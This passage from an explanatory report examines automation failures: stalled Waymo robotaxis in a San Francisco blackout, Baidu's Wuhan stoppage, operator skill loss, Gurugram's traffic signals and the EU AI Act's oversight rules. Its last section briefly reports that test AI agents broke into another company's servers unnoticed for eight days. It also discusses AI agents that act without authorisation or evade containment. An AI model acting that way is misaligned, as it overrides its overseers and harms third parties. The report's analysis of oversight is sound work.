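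This explanation comes from Waymo. City records confirm that cars blocked streets and that the company responded slowly, but they don't show what each car was waiting for.

### From the fire to the suspension

Smart Cities Dive (2025) reported the outage times given by the utility, PG&E. Waymo (2026) filed its own timeline with the California Public Utilities Commission, which authorises driverless passenger service in the state. Two weeks later, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) gave the commission records from the city's transport, fire and emergency departments. Mission Local (2025), a San Francisco news site, reported Waymo's public statements.

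| Time | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 1:09 p.m. | A major outage begins, and peaks about two hours later | PG&E, in Smart Cities Dive |
| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew reaches the substation and has to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic | SFMTA |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own buildings have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal | Waymo |
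| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives the most reports of problem cars | SFMTA |
| Soon after 7 p.m. | Waymo announces the suspension | Mission Local |
| Sunday afternoon | Waymo says its cars are back on the roads | Mission Local |

Waymo said in its filing that it suspended the service because of conditions on the streets. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Mayor Daniel Lurie said he called Waymo's chief executive after hearing that cars were blocking emergency vehicles, and that the company took its cars off the road at his request. Neither account gives the time of the call, so it's unclear whether Waymo had already decided to stop.

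Suspending the service prevented new trips but didn't immediately clear the streets. A car waiting at an intersection still needed an answer, or someone to move it, before it could return to a depot.

### How the backlog formed

When a situation is unclear, a Waymo car sends a question to remote staff. They reply with advice, but the car still drives itself. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they worked well in smaller outages.

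Waymo has not published how many requests its cars sent or how many its staff could answer. Suppose staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 5. If a blackout raises the number received to 50, the backlog grows by 50 − 20 = 30 requests a minute. After ten minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait 300 ÷ 20 = 15 minutes. If requests then return to normal, the backlog shrinks by 15 a minute and takes another 20 minutes to clear.

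| Response to the same surge | Requests a minute | Answers a minute | Backlog after ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50 | 20 | 300 |
| Twice as many staff | 50 | 40 | 100 |
| Cars ask 70 percent less often | 15 | 20 | None |

The staff who answer requests from Waymo's cars would be overwhelmed in a blackout even if they were idle three-quarters of the time on a normal day, and doubling their number wouldn't be enough. Early warning would help more. If an alarm sounded after two minutes and Waymo could then stop new requests, only 60 cars would be waiting, and staff could answer them all in three minutes.

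A real backlog can't keep growing by 30 cars a minute, because a waiting car doesn't send new requests. Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m., and at that rate all of them would be waiting within half an hour. But a stopped car can hold up the cars behind it, including other robotaxis that then need help.

Michele Riva, an engineer riding home that evening, said his car kept moving in a quieter area but stopped a minute from his destination, at a busy intersection where many people were crossing. He waited about three minutes for customer support, then got out and walked (Mijares Torres, 2025, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*).

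Waymo doesn't explain why requests didn't surge until about 5 p.m., nearly four hours after the outage began. The sun had set just before then, which may have made unlit intersections harder to interpret. More people may also have been travelling.

Some experts initially suspected that the blackout had cut the mobile connection between the cars and the remote staff, Axios reported. In a later filing, Waymo blamed the number of requests and didn't mention a lost connection. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. By Waymo's account, the software was supposed to stop the cars and wait for an answer, but the company had not prepared for hundreds of cars doing this at once.

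### How many cars stopped, and for how long?

Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. It also recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The regulator defines these as stops where a car can't proceed without outside help, though Waymo says its cars didn't always need help.

Even if all 1,593 long stops had happened at dark signals, there would have been fewer than 23 for every 100 dark signals crossed. The true rate was lower, because some of those stops happened in congested traffic or for other reasons. The cars could therefore handle most dark signals, as Waymo claims.

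But the number of successful crossings doesn't show how much the stopped cars disrupted traffic. At two minutes each, the recorded stops add up to at least 53 hours of stationary cars, and some lasted far longer. A single car in the wrong lane can hold up a bus full of people.

More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the other cases, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the car, though some of these cars had parked out of the way of traffic. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, puts the number of manual retrievals at 63 or more. It also says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this appears to confuse stops with cars, since there were 829 cars in the area and they averaged nearly two long stops each.

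Waymo was slow to release even these totals. At a conference with regulators on January 9, its representative cited trade secrets and declined to say how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later the company disclosed the number of stops. At a city hearing in March it still wouldn't say how long cars had blocked traffic or how many cars each remote worker supported.

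### Delays to ambulances, fire crews and buses

SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. An ambulance sent at 5:14 p.m. encountered a stopped Waymo car and arrived 40 minutes late. At 5:43 p.m., dispatchers asked Waymo to move a car that was blocking a fire engine from reaching a burning building, and ten minutes later one dispatcher was still on hold.

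Seven of the incidents involved blocked public transport vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls. The longest call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold.

Waymo's hotline had also failed during an emergency on June 8, 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response. On the night of the blackout, Waymo was slow to respond both to the cars waiting for its remote staff and to the people calling the hotline as they tried to remove those cars.

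These records probably miss many incidents, because emergency workers had more urgent work than reporting problems with robotaxis. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand, while the city documented at least four such cases. But the blackout itself caused most of the extra work. Emergency operators took about 40 percent more calls than usual, and the large majority had nothing to do with driverless cars. The city doesn't report whether the late ambulance affected the patient.

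### What has changed since?

Waymo told the regulator that it had added an internal alert for sudden increases in questions about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there have more context and request fewer confirmations. In the queue example, this corresponds to asking less often, which is the only one of the responses that prevents a backlog. SFCTA reports that Waymo also gave hotline staff more training and began sorting problems by urgency.

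California's response has been slower. The Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether robotaxis are safe enough to use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission regulates their passenger service. Both agencies said they were looking into the outage, and the department was already drafting rules for remote staff, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). San Francisco asked the state to require companies to have emergency plans that grow with their fleets, and to test those plans with the city.

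In August 2026, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's expansion to more of the state. The San Diego transit system had objected, citing the blackout as evidence that the cars could block its buses and trolleys. *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) treats that objection as outside the scope of the review, which covered only whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met existing requirements. Before approving the expansion, staff asked Waymo how it would protect riders during major disruptions. They left wider policy to a separate rulemaking, so the approval is not a finding that Waymo had fixed the problem.

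Heavy traffic caused the next large robotaxi disruption in San Francisco. It stranded dozens of Waymo cars after fireworks on July 4, 2026, and some ran out of battery power and needed a tow (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). In a letter to the state's transportation secretary, the mayor said that manual controls for emergency workers had reportedly failed that night. He asked for statewide standards and a working override (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026).

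Waymo's emergency response therefore did poorly on July 4, but the day did not test its cars' new behaviour at dark signals. The company avoided another test in November by pausing service. It suspended Bay Area rides on November 18 as a storm flooded streets, and days later announced with the mayor that it would pause rides before the next storms arrived, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Pausing rides in advance is sensible when a storm is forecast, but earthquakes and substation fires come without warning.

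### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of March 31, 2026, at least 100 robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China, according to Reuters (2026). They belonged to Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu with more than 500 cars in the city. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) reports that some stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides. Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026) reports that passengers waited for hours and that videos appeared to show other vehicles rear-ending some of the cars. Police reported no injuries.

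The police blamed a "system failure" but were still investigating the next day. According to EVMagz, a small trade site, customer service staff mentioned network problems, but Baidu had not yet given an official explanation.

Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) treats both stoppages as evidence that centralised cloud systems make robotaxis vulnerable. This may be right about Wuhan, but in San Francisco the known bottleneck was people answering questions. Most of the San Francisco cars eventually drove on by themselves, whereas the Wuhan police described cars that could not move.

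The two failures would also need different fixes. Waymo could reduce its backlog by having its cars send fewer requests, but that wouldn't help a car that had lost its connection or whose own system had failed. If a network failure was the cause in Wuhan, cars that could pull over without instructions would have left the traffic lanes clear.

### Why do identical cars fail together?

Suppose 100 human drivers each have a 2 percent chance of freezing at a strange intersection, independently of one another. On average two will freeze, and there is practically no chance that all 100 will. Now suppose 100 robotaxis share a software flaw that makes all of them freeze in one unusual situation out of 50, and none of them in the rest. The average is still two, but traffic can easily get around two stopped cars and may not be able to get around 100.

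Waymo's cars ran the same software, but each saw different traffic, so many crossed dark signals without trouble while others stopped. The cars also shared a limited number of remote staff, which turned separate stops into a common-cause failure. Even cars with completely different software would have become stuck if they had relied on the same overloaded staff.

Human drivers can also all hesitate at once, for example in fog or at a confusing junction, but each decides when to go without waiting for a control room. Elon Musk claimed that the blackout did not affect Tesla's robotaxis, but those in San Francisco had human drivers on board, so this is little evidence of how they would have managed alone.

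Shared software also makes problems faster to fix, because Waymo can send a new rule to every car. A human driver who learns how to cross a dark intersection doesn't teach other drivers, and a public information campaign reaches only some of them. In summer 2026, Waymo updated its software to handle emergency road closures and construction zones better, after its cars had driven into construction zones on freeways. The recall took six weeks, according to *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026).

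An update that reaches every car may still leave some problems unsolved. Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026) reports that in November state regulators barred Waymo from California freeways after a series of safety incidents, but it doesn't specify whether any involved construction zones.

A fix can also introduce the same new fault in every car. Waymo's cars asked staff for confirmation so that they wouldn't enter an intersection when it wasn't safe, and the blackout update makes them ask less often. This removes little protection if staff nearly always told cars to go ahead, but if staff often told them to wait, the update could replace blocked intersections with collisions. Waymo's answer to the regulator doesn't include how often staff told cars to wait.

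## Can people still take over when control is automated?

People can take over from an automatic controller if they notice that it is failing and have permission to act, a working manual control, recent practice and enough time. Traffic police in Gurugram, a city near Delhi, regularly do this at rush hour. It is harder in a control room where people have to step in only once every several years, because the staff on shift may never have done the job by hand.

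From December 2027, European Union law will require human oversight of some AI used in traffic and electricity control. It isn't yet clear which traffic signals the law will cover.

### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. She argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator no longer does the routine work but still has to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong.

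Taking over requires a feel for the equipment, which fades without practice. Suppose an operator has to raise the temperature of a tank from 60 to 70 degrees. A practised operator opens the steam valve by about the right amount and eases it back in time. Someone out of practice opens it too far, and the temperature overshoots to 75. They then close it too far, and the temperature drops to 66. At that point the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is still faulty or their own corrections are causing the swings.

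People also forget knowledge they rarely use, so classroom teaching doesn't replace practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators would not have.

When operators take over, they also need to know what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out. In 2003, operators in Ohio would have had about an hour to act if their alarms had worked, but operators in Spain had only seconds in 2025.

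Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even a highly motivated person can't effectively monitor a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. The system therefore needs an alarm, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Twenty years later, nobody in FirstEnergy's control room noticed that the alarm had failed.

A computer may use more information and decide faster than a person can. The operator then can't check each decision as the computer makes it and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

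Operators need more skill in an emergency than on an ordinary day, so Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automation may require the most training. Suppose ten operators share the shifts in a control room, with one on duty at a time. If the automation requires a takeover 100 times a year, each operator takes over about ten times a year. If a more reliable system requires only two takeovers a year, each operator takes over about once every five years.

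### Do operators really lose the skill?

Bainbridge's evidence that skill fades is indirect. She cites studies in which experienced operators changed a plant's output smoothly while inexperienced ones overshot, but those studies compared different people. A better test would measure the same operators before and after six months of only monitoring. She also gives no figures for how fast skill fades, so managers can't use her paper to work out how often staff should practise.

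Government agencies still share her concern. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, warns that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose the skills they need when it fails. The warning is plausible, but the guidance cites no measurements of skill loss.

Two of the outages described earlier fit the argument. Montgomery County's engineers had to track down a retired contractor to help diagnose their traffic computer, and several attempts to restart parts of Spain's grid failed. But neither isolates the effect of automation, because the county's computer was about 30 years old and restarting a national grid was never routine work.

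Automation can also help people in an emergency. Bainbridge describes a study in which pilots controlled a simulated aircraft better with an autopilot when the cockpit was complex, though people did better by hand when they had only one thing to control. In another study, pilots with an autopilot reported planning more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because they no longer had to steer. They reported planning less deeply when the trouble came from outside the aircraft.

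These benefits depend on the autopilot working, so they don't contradict Bainbridge's point about what happens when the automation fails. She also cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work.

#### What kind of practice helps?

Bainbridge's simplest remedy is to let operators control the equipment by hand for a short period in every shift. If that is too risky or expensive, they need a simulator. A crude simulator can teach how a plant generally behaves, but people need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions.

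The training also has to match the fault. According to the studies Bainbridge cites, pictures of a control panel are enough to teach operators to recognise some faults that show in steady readings. For faults that show only in how readings change over time, operators need a moving simulation. Operators cannot rehearse unforeseen faults, so she recommends that they practise working out problems from known facts as well as following procedures.

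She warns against deliberately making the automation fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. A traffic agency could avoid losing their trust by announcing its drills. Staff might run one quiet junction by hand for half an hour a month, causing a few minor delays. A grid operator would need a simulator for most exercises, since a mistake on the real network could cut off thousands of customers.

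### Gurugram's police and the adaptive signals

In 2022, police in Gurugram said the city's new adaptive signals would need no manual intervention and that officers at those junctions would move to other duties, according to Hindustan Times' *75 new adaptive traffic lights to be installed at 75 intersections*. By August 2025, the Gurugram Metropolitan Development Authority (GMDA) had 109 adaptive signals in operation. Staff could also control them remotely, and an engineer worked at the police control room, according to Hindustan Times' *GMDA connects live feed from 109 smart signals with traffic tower*.

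In September 2026, Gurugram's smart signal system covered 111 intersections, but police still often took manual control at the busiest ones, according to Hindustan Times' *Gurugram smart signals struggle in rush hours, cops switch to manual mode*. One officer said the signals worked well in steady afternoon traffic but struggled in the morning and evening rush hours. Police blamed sudden lane changes, motorcycles squeezing through gaps, and queues spilling back from one junction to another.

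Limited camera range may be part of the problem. Manoj Saini, the GMDA official who looks after the project, said the cameras detect vehicles within 20 to 30 metres, enough room for about four cars per lane. If the software has no other information, it can't distinguish a queue of five cars from one that stretches for a kilometre. An officer can look further down the road or ask a colleague at the next junction.

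Satyapal Yadav, an assistant commissioner of the traffic police, told the newspaper that officers also step in when roads flood or traffic is diverted. They regularly switch off the automatic timers, but he said "there are no specific protocols we follow". Officers therefore must decide for themselves when to take control and when to give it back. Two officers at neighbouring junctions could each clear their own queue by sending the traffic to the other's junction.

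#### Are the signals breaking down?

GMDA officials replied that all 111 intersections and 141 cameras were fully working and that they had no record of any long breakdown. They said disruptions were rare and usually happened during long power cuts. The cameras have two batteries, and three teams make weekly checks.

GMDA keeps no separate record of minor breakdowns or maintenance calls and has no data on average repair times, so it is hard to check Saini's statement that teams repair cameras within four hours. He acknowledged that heavy dust can blur the cameras' view and that periodic breakdowns can stop them detecting traffic. Near Sector 70, the newspaper found a signal that was often out of service with no officer present.

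Officers may override a working controller because its timing is poor, so even a perfect record of breakdowns wouldn't show whether the signals handle rush hour well. GMDA would learn more by logging each override, with the time, the reason, and the queues on every approach before and after.

The police say they have to intervene to prevent kilometre-long queues, but the newspaper reports no measurements that would test this. An officer might clear one road while a longer queue builds on another. The city could leave the signals on automatic on randomly chosen evenings, with officers standing by in case a junction jams, and compare total delay with evenings when the police intervene.

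An override doesn't prove that the automation was wrong, either. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched it to manual. She suggested that skilled work matters to people's confidence and status as well as to the plant. In Gurugram, though, the police have asked for signals at more junctions, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026), so they evidently find signals useful.

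#### The aim of no manual intervention

Saini said GMDA's aim was "zero manual intervention". For now, officers at the busiest junctions are unlikely to lose their skills, because they get so much practice. If GMDA achieves its aim, they will lose that practice, but roads will still flood. The city would then need drills and a written procedure, which it can manage without today.

Hindustan Times' *GMDA plans more traffic signals that adjust to traffic flow* describes a GMDA tender for 15 new controllers with manual, automatic and vehicle-responsive modes. An officer could still take over at those junctions, so zero intervention is more sensible as a target for ordinary days than as a rule without exceptions.

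### Restoring power by hand in Ukraine

In December 2015, a cyberattack cut power to about 225,000 customers of three electricity distribution companies in Ukraine. The companies sent crews to substations to close the circuit breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. Their remote-control systems took much longer to recover, so staff kept operating parts of the networks manually.

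This was possible because the breakers had controls that people could operate on site. The companies also needed enough crews to reach the substations, and people who knew which breakers they could safely close.

The task was easier than restarting Spain's grid because the high-voltage network that supplied the Ukrainian companies still had power, so crews only had to reconnect customers to it.

### What a takeover needs

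Each of these cases depended on the same five conditions:

- **Detection:** someone notices that the automation has failed or is making bad decisions.
- **Authority:** that person may intervene without waiting for permission that comes too late.
- **A working manual control:** the switch, panel or breaker still works when the automation doesn't.
- **Trained people:** enough staff know how to run the equipment and have practised recently.
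- **Time:** they can finish before the failure causes serious harm.

The lack of any one of these conditions can prevent a takeover. The table compares Gurugram's signals with cases where a condition was missing.

| Condition | Gurugram | Where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Officers can see the queues, if they are present | FirstEnergy's alarms stopped without warning |
| Authority | Police may override, but have no protocol | South Africa's informal pointsmen had no legal authority |
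| Manual control | Officers can switch off the automatic timers | Minnechaug's lights had no manual override |
| Trained people | Officers at busy junctions practise regularly | Waymo had too few remote staff for the surge in requests |
| Time | Usually minutes, as queues grow | Spain's operators had 22 seconds |

Staff must complete every step of a takeover in the time available. Suppose bad signal timing makes a queue grow by 12 cars a minute, and the road has room for 96 cars before the queue blocks the next junction. Staff then have eight minutes. If they need five minutes to notice the problem, two to get permission and four to reach the signal cabinet, they will be three minutes late. An alarm that cut detection to one minute would let them finish with a minute to spare.

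Automatic protection is sometimes better than relying on a person. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap, and said that failures which develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. Conflict monitors in traffic signals respond automatically because no officer could react fast enough when crossing streets both get a green light. Bainbridge added that nobody should build a system if reliable protection is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

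### Which systems will the EU rules cover?

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk, including safety components in the management of road traffic and electricity supply. The duties for such systems will apply from December 2, 2027, under a postponement that took effect in July 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

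The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* classes an AI system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as high-risk, but not a platform that analyses traffic flow without directly triggering any change. Going by these examples, AI that sets signal timings, as Gurugram's system does, would be high-risk in a European city. Google's Green Light probably would not be, because engineers decide whether to enter its suggestions.

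The amended law makes the status of signal controllers less certain. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), AI has no safety function if its maker intends it only for purposes such as performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation. A company could argue that its signal software has no safety function because it exists only to reduce delay.

That argument might not be enough. Under the amended definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, a component also counts as a safety component if its failure endangers people or property. A conflict monitor would still prevent crossing traffic from getting green lights at the same time, but the European Commission's examples also mention gridlock and blocked ambulances. The Commission published these examples in draft guidelines in May 2026, two months before the definition changed, so they don't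 settle the question.

The electricity examples are also hard to tell apart. AI that detects anomalies to support decisions about critical functions, such as grid stability, is high-risk, but AI that warns a control room of a likely outage is not. This is because the warning is only one precaution among several and an operator decides what to do. The Commission reasons that a false warning would not cause an outage.

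This reasoning doesn't account for warnings that never come, which were the problem with FirstEnergy's alarms. Staff who rely on an AI warning tool may stop checking the measurements themselves.

Many existing systems may not have to meet the Act's duties for years. Legal 500 explains that a high-risk system in use before the deadline comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. A separate rule covers systems intended for public authorities, which run many cities' signals, and the Act as adopted in 2024 gave those systems until August 2030 to comply.

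### Do the rules provide for a real takeover?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose suitable people to do this. CISA's guidance covers similar topics and lists automated control of vehicle traffic as a safety concern, but it is voluntary.

| Condition | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | CISA guidance |
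|---|---|---|
| Detection | Overseers must be able to spot anomalies | Log inputs and outputs, and set limits for safe behaviour |
| Authority | Overseers must have the necessary authority | Define roles and write procedures for interventions |
| Manual control | Overseers must be able to override the system or stop it safely | Keep a way back to conventional automation or manual control |
| Trained people | Overseers must have the necessary competence and training | Maintain the skills to operate without AI |
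| Time | No minimum | No minimum, but limit AI control without a human in the loop |

On paper, both cover the first four conditions. But Article 26 requires competence in overseeing the AI, which is different from being able to do its job. A technician could know how to interpret the software's warnings and press stop without ever having run a junction by hand in heavy traffic. CISA is clearer about this and suggests training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as voltage readings or their own senses. Neither specifies how often people should practise.

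The lack of a minimum time is understandable, because an operator may have an hour in one emergency and seconds in another. But a regulator could require each operator to measure how long a takeover takes, compare it with how quickly a failure could cause harm, and install automatic protection if the takeover is too slow.

Bainbridge's argument also raises a problem for human oversight in general. If an agency uses AI because it makes better timing decisions than people can, an overseer cannot reliably tell a good decision from a bad one at the time. She suggested having the computer decide using methods and speeds that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. An agency could also have overseers watch results such as queue lengths and the longest wait, instead of judging every change of lights.

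Technical standards may add more detailed requirements. The first harmonised standard for the AI Act covers quality management, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (December 2026). A company that follows the standard can presume that it meets the Act's quality-management duties, but not its human-oversight duty.

CISA's most practical advice for traffic agencies is to decide in advance when a system should return to non-AI control. In Gurugram, for example, a signal could switch to a stored rush-hour plan whenever the queue on any approach passed a set length. The city would need detectors further back than 30 metres to measure these queues. Officers would have to take over only if the stored plan also failed, and GMDA would have a record of every switch from adaptive control to the stored plan.

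## Do past outages show how people would cope with failures of advanced AI?

Past outages are a reasonable guide to what happens when an AI service stops working, but a poor one to what happens when an AI system keeps running and makes bad decisions. They are also a poor guide to AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own, for example by running commands on a computer) that do things nobody authorised. People manage at a dark traffic signal because they can see that it has failed, they can follow a simple rule, and a crew will eventually arrive to make repairs, which the signal does nothing to evade.

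In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers, and OpenAI took eight days to notice. Part of the comparison with past outages can therefore draw on a real AI failure.

### Who compares AI failures with power cuts?

Andrej Karpathy, formerly Tesla's director of AI, gave a talk in June 2025, a few days after several large language models had gone down and left people unable to work. In *Software Is Changing (Again)*, Karpathy (2025) called this an "intelligence brownout", comparing it to unreliable voltage on a power grid, and expected the effect to grow as people relied more on the models. He also noted that AI providers, unlike electricity companies, don't compete for physical space, so a user can choose among half a dozen and switch easily.

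An ice storm left the writer Robin Sloan's parents in northern Michigan without power for two weeks. They had a generator and did fine, though their internet connection took even longer to return. With that storm in mind, Sloan (2025) considers in *What happens when the intelligence goes out?* whether people could keep a smaller AI model at home as a backup, like a generator. He doubts it, because he has seen computing move further from the user over the past decade. Karpathy is a little more hopeful, since some models already run well on a small desktop computer.

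In the CleanTechnica opinion piece *The Real AI Safety Discussion That Just Isn't Happening* (2026), Jennifer Sensiba uses the 2003 blackout as a warning. She argues that AI companies put almost all their effort into preventing failures and should plan with emergency managers for those they can't prevent. In the 2021 Texas freeze, grid operators had only minutes to cut off customers to keep the whole grid from collapsing, so they couldn't have worked out a procedure on the spot. She wants AI companies, utilities and governments to agree beforehand on who gives the orders.

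The argument below is a test case based on the conditions that made earlier outages manageable. None of these three writers claims that people will cope with AI failures because they have coped with power cuts.

### The argument and its six premises

1. People notice the failure.
2. The system stops or enters a safe state.
3. A simple fallback exists, and everyone involved knows it.
4. People can do the work themselves at reduced capacity.
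5. The failure is limited in place and time, so outside help arrives.
6. The failed system does not respond to attempts to contain it.

People coped with outages that met these conditions. If AI failures also meet them, people will probably cope with those too.

A signal that goes dark in a storm comes close to meeting all six. It clearly meets the last one, because the cause of the outage, such as a tree that fell on a power line, doesn't adapt to the crew's repairs.

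Real outages have often not fit the pattern. In 2003, operators in Ohio didn't notice that their alarms had stopped working. When robotaxis stalled in San Francisco, they blocked the road, so stopping wasn't safe. Some outages may also have killed people at home while traffic kept moving, so "coping" overstates how well people did.

If a premise doesn't hold for some kind of AI failure, past outages give no reason to expect people to cope well with it. People might still cope well, but the evidence for that has to come from somewhere else.

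### When an AI service goes down

Comparing people who use chatbots with people who don't is a poor way to measure reliance on AI. *Beyond Code* (2025) explains that people who adopt an AI tool early may differ from others in skill or motivation. An outage avoids this problem because it is a natural experiment, like Chicago's broken street lamps, and it cuts off all users at once.

*Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) uses ChatGPT outages to study US share trading. The researchers found eight major outages during trading hours between February and August 2023, according to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, an article from their university. The outages lasted from about 18 minutes to four hours, averaging roughly two hours. The team checked news sources to make sure no other services had failed at the same times.

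During ChatGPT outages, trading volume fell by about 10 percent relative to its average level. The fall began around half an hour into an outage, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest information and not to place orders. The fall was larger for companies that had just released news.

Chong compares this with earlier research on power cuts, in which share turnover fell by 3 to 7 percent on the first full day of a cut affecting 0.5 percent of US electricity customers. The chatbot outages look worse, but these figures cover different lengths of time. US exchanges are open for six and a half hours a day. If trading were spread evenly over those hours, a 10 percent fall lasting two hours would remove

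10% × 2/6.5 ≈ 3%

of the day's volume, which is at the low end of the range for power cuts. The power cuts also affected only one customer in 200, whereas a ChatGPT outage can affect every user.

Investors who traded less may still have coped. Some may have waited an hour, and others may have sensibly decided not to trade without the analysis they wanted. The market stayed open throughout. The study is therefore better evidence of how many people depended on the tool than of how well they managed without it.

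A second study, *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026), looked at small investors. According to slides on the research, they made about four fewer trades per stock every five minutes during ChatGPT outages, a fall of 6.3 percent from the average of 65.

Losing a chatbot can even help some people. After Italy banned ChatGPT, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared the daily output of more than 36,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy and other European countries. Less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better work, while experienced ones got less done on routine tasks. But a ban gives people more reason to find a replacement than an outage does, because they expect to lose the tool for weeks.

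#### Would people cope as well now?

The evidence on share trading is from 2023, ChatGPT's first year, when investors had until recently done the same work without it. People who have relied on AI for ten years may have lost the skill, as Bainbridge warned about industrial operators, and new employees may never have learned it.

Service disruptions also appear to have become more common. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* describes an analysis of problems that US users reported to the website Downdetector. The analysis counted days on which an AI service received more than ten times its median number of reports. Four major services together had six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Anthropic's Claude. Some of the increase may reflect growth, since a service that has gained many users can pass that threshold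 without having become less reliable.

Switching to another provider works best if few people need to do it. Suppose three providers each receive 100 million requests an hour and can handle 130 million. If one fails and its users split equally between the other two, each of those receives 150 million. Together they can answer 260 million of the 300 million requests, so about 13 percent go unanswered.

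This resembles the three power lines in the earlier example, where an overloaded line disconnects and leaves everyone without power. But an overloaded AI provider can reject the extra requests and keep serving the rest, so one provider's failure doesn't have to bring down the others.

A chatbot can stop in the middle of an answer without harm, but interrupting an automated task could do more damage. For example, an AI agent that stopped halfway through moving a hospital's records could leave them divided between two databases.

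### When bad decisions go unnoticed

When a system fails silently, people don't know to start using a fallback. Drivers in Montgomery County knew how to treat a dark traffic signal, but that didn't help in 2009, because the signals were lit and running the wrong timing plan.

Individual mistakes may be just as hard to recognise when an AI system handles applications for a public benefit. Suppose the system wrongly rejects 50 of the 10,000 applications it decides each day, and a software update then doubles that number to 100. Each applicant sees only one decision, and wrongful rejections happened before the update too.

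If staff recheck 50 decisions a day, or 350 a week, they would expect to find about two wrongful rejections a week before the update and three or four afterwards. But even at the old error rate, they would find three or more in about one week out of four, so finding three or four in a single week wouldn't prove that the error rate had risen. Meanwhile, the update would wrongly reject an extra 350 people every week.

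The agency might have a good fallback, such as sending every application to a person, but staff would use it only once somebody recognised the problem. If 20 agencies used the same model, the update could introduce the same fault in all of them, and none could lend staff to the others.

Extra checks help only if they don't all miss the same errors. Dung and Mai (2025) make this point about the safeguards that AI companies place on their models. If three checks each miss 10 percent of bad decisions independently, one bad decision in 1,000 gets past all three. If they all miss the same decisions, 100 in 1,000 do. A person who rechecks an AI's decisions but reads only the AI's own summary of each case is likely to miss some of the same errors as the AI.

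#### Would testing find the problem first?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would expect testing to find many such faults before they mattered. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that an AI system would have to prove reliable at less important work before anyone let it make consequential decisions. Their example is a robot told to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible. If the robot ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paper clips, its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it.

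Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong for faults as obvious as theft but weaker for the benefits system, which worked acceptably in testing and became worse only after an update. They also recommend monitoring AI after deployment and requiring companies to report harmful events, which would help more in this case. They point out that the AI Incident Database relies on news reports, so it is likely to miss failures that nobody thought worth reporting.

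Silent failures are in one respect easier to deal with than the agents described next, because a faulty benefits system doesn't try to evade the staff correcting it. The company that sold it may still argue that nothing is wrong.

### The July 2026 Hugging Face incident

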